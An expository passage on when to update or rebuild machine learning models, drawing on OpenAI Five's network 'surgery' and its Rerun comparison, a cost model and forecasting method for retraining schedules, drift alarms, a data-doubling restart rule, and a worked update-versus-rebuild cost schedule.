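OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the system from June 2018 to April 2019 while the game, the network and the training code kept changing. About every two weeks, the researchers moved the weights into a changed network and continued training, a procedure they called surgery. They did this more than twenty times, and the largest change took the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters.

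Surgery is meant to keep the model's behaviour the same when the change is made. To add units to a layer, the team gave them random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. In the earlier widening example, where the network outputs 1.8, a third unit that outputs 2.1 would add 0 × 2.1, so the answer would still be 1.8. The new outgoing weight still has a gradient because the unit's output isn't zero, so training can change the weight and the unit can begin to affect the answer.

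By the time OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019, its training had used 770 ± 50 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10²² floating-point operations. The team then trained a new model, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game with the final network architecture. Rerun took two months and 150 ± 5 petaFLOP/s-days, about a fifth of the compute, and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped training it.

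These totals cover only the processors that adjusted the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the spending. Most of the rest went to running the training games. Berner and colleagues warn that the figure for OpenAI Five is rough, because it is based on a simplified history of the run and leaves out compute used before the last restart from random weights.

The team needed the ten months of experiments to arrive at Rerun's design, so it could not have started Rerun in June 2018 and saved four fifths of its compute. The realistic alternative was to retrain from scratch after each change. The team's naive estimate is that twenty retrainings of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though it would probably have made fewer changes in that case. If each run had used as much compute as Rerun, twenty runs would have used 3,000 petaFLOP/s-days, almost four times as much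 as OpenAI Five.

The break-even point is much lower than twenty. Five runs the size of Rerun would have used 750 petaFLOP/s-days, about the same as the whole series of updates. If the team could have saved up its changes and retrained only three or four times, training from scratch would have used less compute. But the team would have had no strong player to test each change against in the meantime, and it couldn't choose when the game's publisher released a new version. It moved to one new version only eight days before the match with the world champions, too late for a two-month run.

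Updating seemed to limit the final result, since OpenAI Five levelled off below Rerun. The old weights may have caused this, but Rerun also trained on the final version of the game with the final network throughout, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

One known flaw came from an abandoned experiment. The researchers had briefly varied how much each player valued the team's reward over its own, and had given the network 128 extra parameters to represent this setting. Surgery couldn't easily remove parameters, so they stayed. Someone later set them to zero while debugging, and the changed model won about 55% of its games against the unchanged one, an improvement that months of further training had not produced.

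A rebuild can introduce problems that the old model did not have. Rerun's skill fell as it began to use Divine Rapier, an item that other players can pick up when its owner dies. Rerun had access to the item from the start, while OpenAI Five encountered it only after learning to give full weight to the team's reward, which may be why OpenAI Five did not have this problem. A developer who rebuilds may therefore need to reproduce part of the order in which the old model learned.

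### Weighing retraining against an ageing model

OpenAI's team had to keep up with its own changes. Many developers have a settled design and need to decide only how long to leave a model in service while the world changes around it. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat this as a cost to minimise over a number of periods:

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period,

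where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of all the predictions in a period being wrong. The retraining cost should include staff time and the risk of deploying a new model as well as compute.

Suppose retraining costs $30,000, each error costs $1 and the model makes 100,000 predictions per period, so α is 0.3. A new model has an error rate of 10% in its first period, and the rate rises by 3 points in each later one. The current model is already one period old. The best schedules over eight periods are:

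| Retrainings | When | Retraining cost | Sum of error rates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 1 | Period 4 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 1.58 |
| 2 | Periods 3 and 6 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 1.67 |

One retraining is best, at a total of $158,000. If retraining cost only $10,000, two would be better than one.

In practice the developer doesn't know the future error rates. Regol and colleagues propose a method called UPF that forecasts them with a simple regression on the record of past models. Its inputs are when a model was trained, when it was used, the gap between the two and how much the data had shifted. The forecast is a range of possible error rates, which UPF uses to calculate a range of total costs for retraining now and another for waiting. It retrains if the 95th percentile of cost is lower for retraining than for waiting, which guards against an unexpectedly high cost.

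The researchers tested UPF on electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, video game reviews, wildlife photographs and two synthetic datasets. Over a range of values of α, it had the lowest cost on every dataset except flight delays, where an older method, CARA, was slightly better. On electricity prices, UPF closed about 47% of the gap between the best alternative and a perfect schedule chosen with knowledge of the future, but on fake reviews the improvement was negligible.

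In the electricity results, the method also retrained less often than the perfect schedule when retraining cost was low (α = 0.1). It averaged 2.5 retrainings at a cost of 2.24, while the perfect schedule averaged 5.6 at a cost of 1.93. When retraining cost was high (α = 0.9), the method averaged 0.1 retrainings and the perfect schedule had none. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a summary by the same team, notes that a rough estimate of α is enough.

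A simpler policy is to retrain when an alarm detects a change, but the evidence on alarms is mixed. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared alarms with a fixed schedule in simple linear classifiers that could be retrained only a limited number of times. On synthetic data with a sudden change, the fixed schedule was 9 points more accurate than either kind of alarm, and on gradual changes the gap was 10 to 16 points. Alarms based on the error rate often used up the retrainings on random fluctuations before the real change came. In tests by Regol and colleagues, however, the ADWIN alarm had a lower cost than a fixed schedule on six of the seven datasets. A developer should probably try both on past data before relying on either.

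UPF determines when to retrain, but not whether to update the existing model or rebuild it. To choose, the developer needs a cost and an error forecast for each option.

### Restarting when the data have doubled

Qu and colleagues offer a rule that doesn't require a forecast. They restart from random weights once the dataset has more than doubled since the last restart. If a developer starts with 1,000 examples and adds 1,000 each round, the restarts come at 3,000, 7,000, 15,000 and 31,000 examples.

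The picture team, with one million pictures and 300,000 more each year, would rebuild in year 4 (2.2 million pictures) and again in year 12 (4.6 million). The lengthening intervals limit the total compute spent on rebuilding. If the compute for a rebuild is proportional to the amount of data, all the rebuilds so far together use less than twice as much as the latest one.

The rule came from experiments with one image network on CIFAR-10, in which the researchers restarted every 1, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. Restarts needed to be more frequent in the early rounds, when each new batch was large compared with the existing data. The researchers kept all the old data and judged restarts by accuracy, so the rule doesn't minimise training compute. It also doesn't account for changes in the kind of data or in the design. A team with no evidence of its own can reasonably use the rule to schedule a first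 check.

### A worked schedule

Suppose a rebuild costs 100 units and an update costs 40. Each update also leaves the model a little worse than a rebuilt one, and the extra errors cost 8 units after the first update, 16 after the second, and so on.

| Version | Route | Training | Extra errors | Total | Average per version so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rebuild | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | Update | 40 | 8 | 48 | 74 |
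| 3 | Update | 40 | 16 | 56 | 68 |
| 4 | Update | 40 | 24 | 64 | 67 |
| 5 | Update | 40 | 32 | 72 | 68 |

The developer should rebuild when the next update would cost more than the average cost per version so far. Here that happens at version 5, where an update would cost 72 units and the average is 67. A rebuild costs more than an update for version 5 itself but makes later versions cheaper, so the developer should update instead if version 5 were the last.

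The number of updates to make before rebuilding depends on how fast the cost of the extra errors grows. If that cost rose by 2 units per update instead of 8, the developer should make seven updates before rebuilding. If it rose by 30, the developer should make only one, since making three would raise the average cost per version from 85 units to 100. When the growth rate is unknown, a trial to measure it is therefore well worth a few units.

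| Sign | Possible cause | Cheap trial |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a fixed set of old examples falls with each version | Forgetting | Repeat part of the last update with more replay |
| Test accuracy levels off earlier with each update | Lost plasticity | Run the whole series on a small network and compare it with a small network trained from scratch on the same data |
| New text takes many more tokens than with a current tokenizer | Outdated tokenizer | Tokenize a sample with both, which needs no training |
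| Competitors get better results from the same compute | Outdated architecture | Train small models of both designs from scratch, then try moving old weights into the new one |
| The network contains parts or settings that nobody would choose now | Old design error | Switch the part off, or set its weights to zero, and test |
| An update costs nearly as much as a rebuild | Rising replay cost | Repeat the last update on a small network with half the old data |

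More replay, a method for restoring plasticity such as shrink-and-perturb, or a small repair to the network may fix the problem without a rebuild. If starting from random weights still does better in the trial, the developer can extend the trial with the crossover test described earlier before paying for the full run.

If a rebuild takes longer than the interval between releases, the developer also has to keep updating the old model while the new one trains, and pay for both. The old model should stay in service until the new one beats it on both old and new material. Qu and colleagues also took this precaution, keeping the previous network whenever accuracy on held-out data did not rise.
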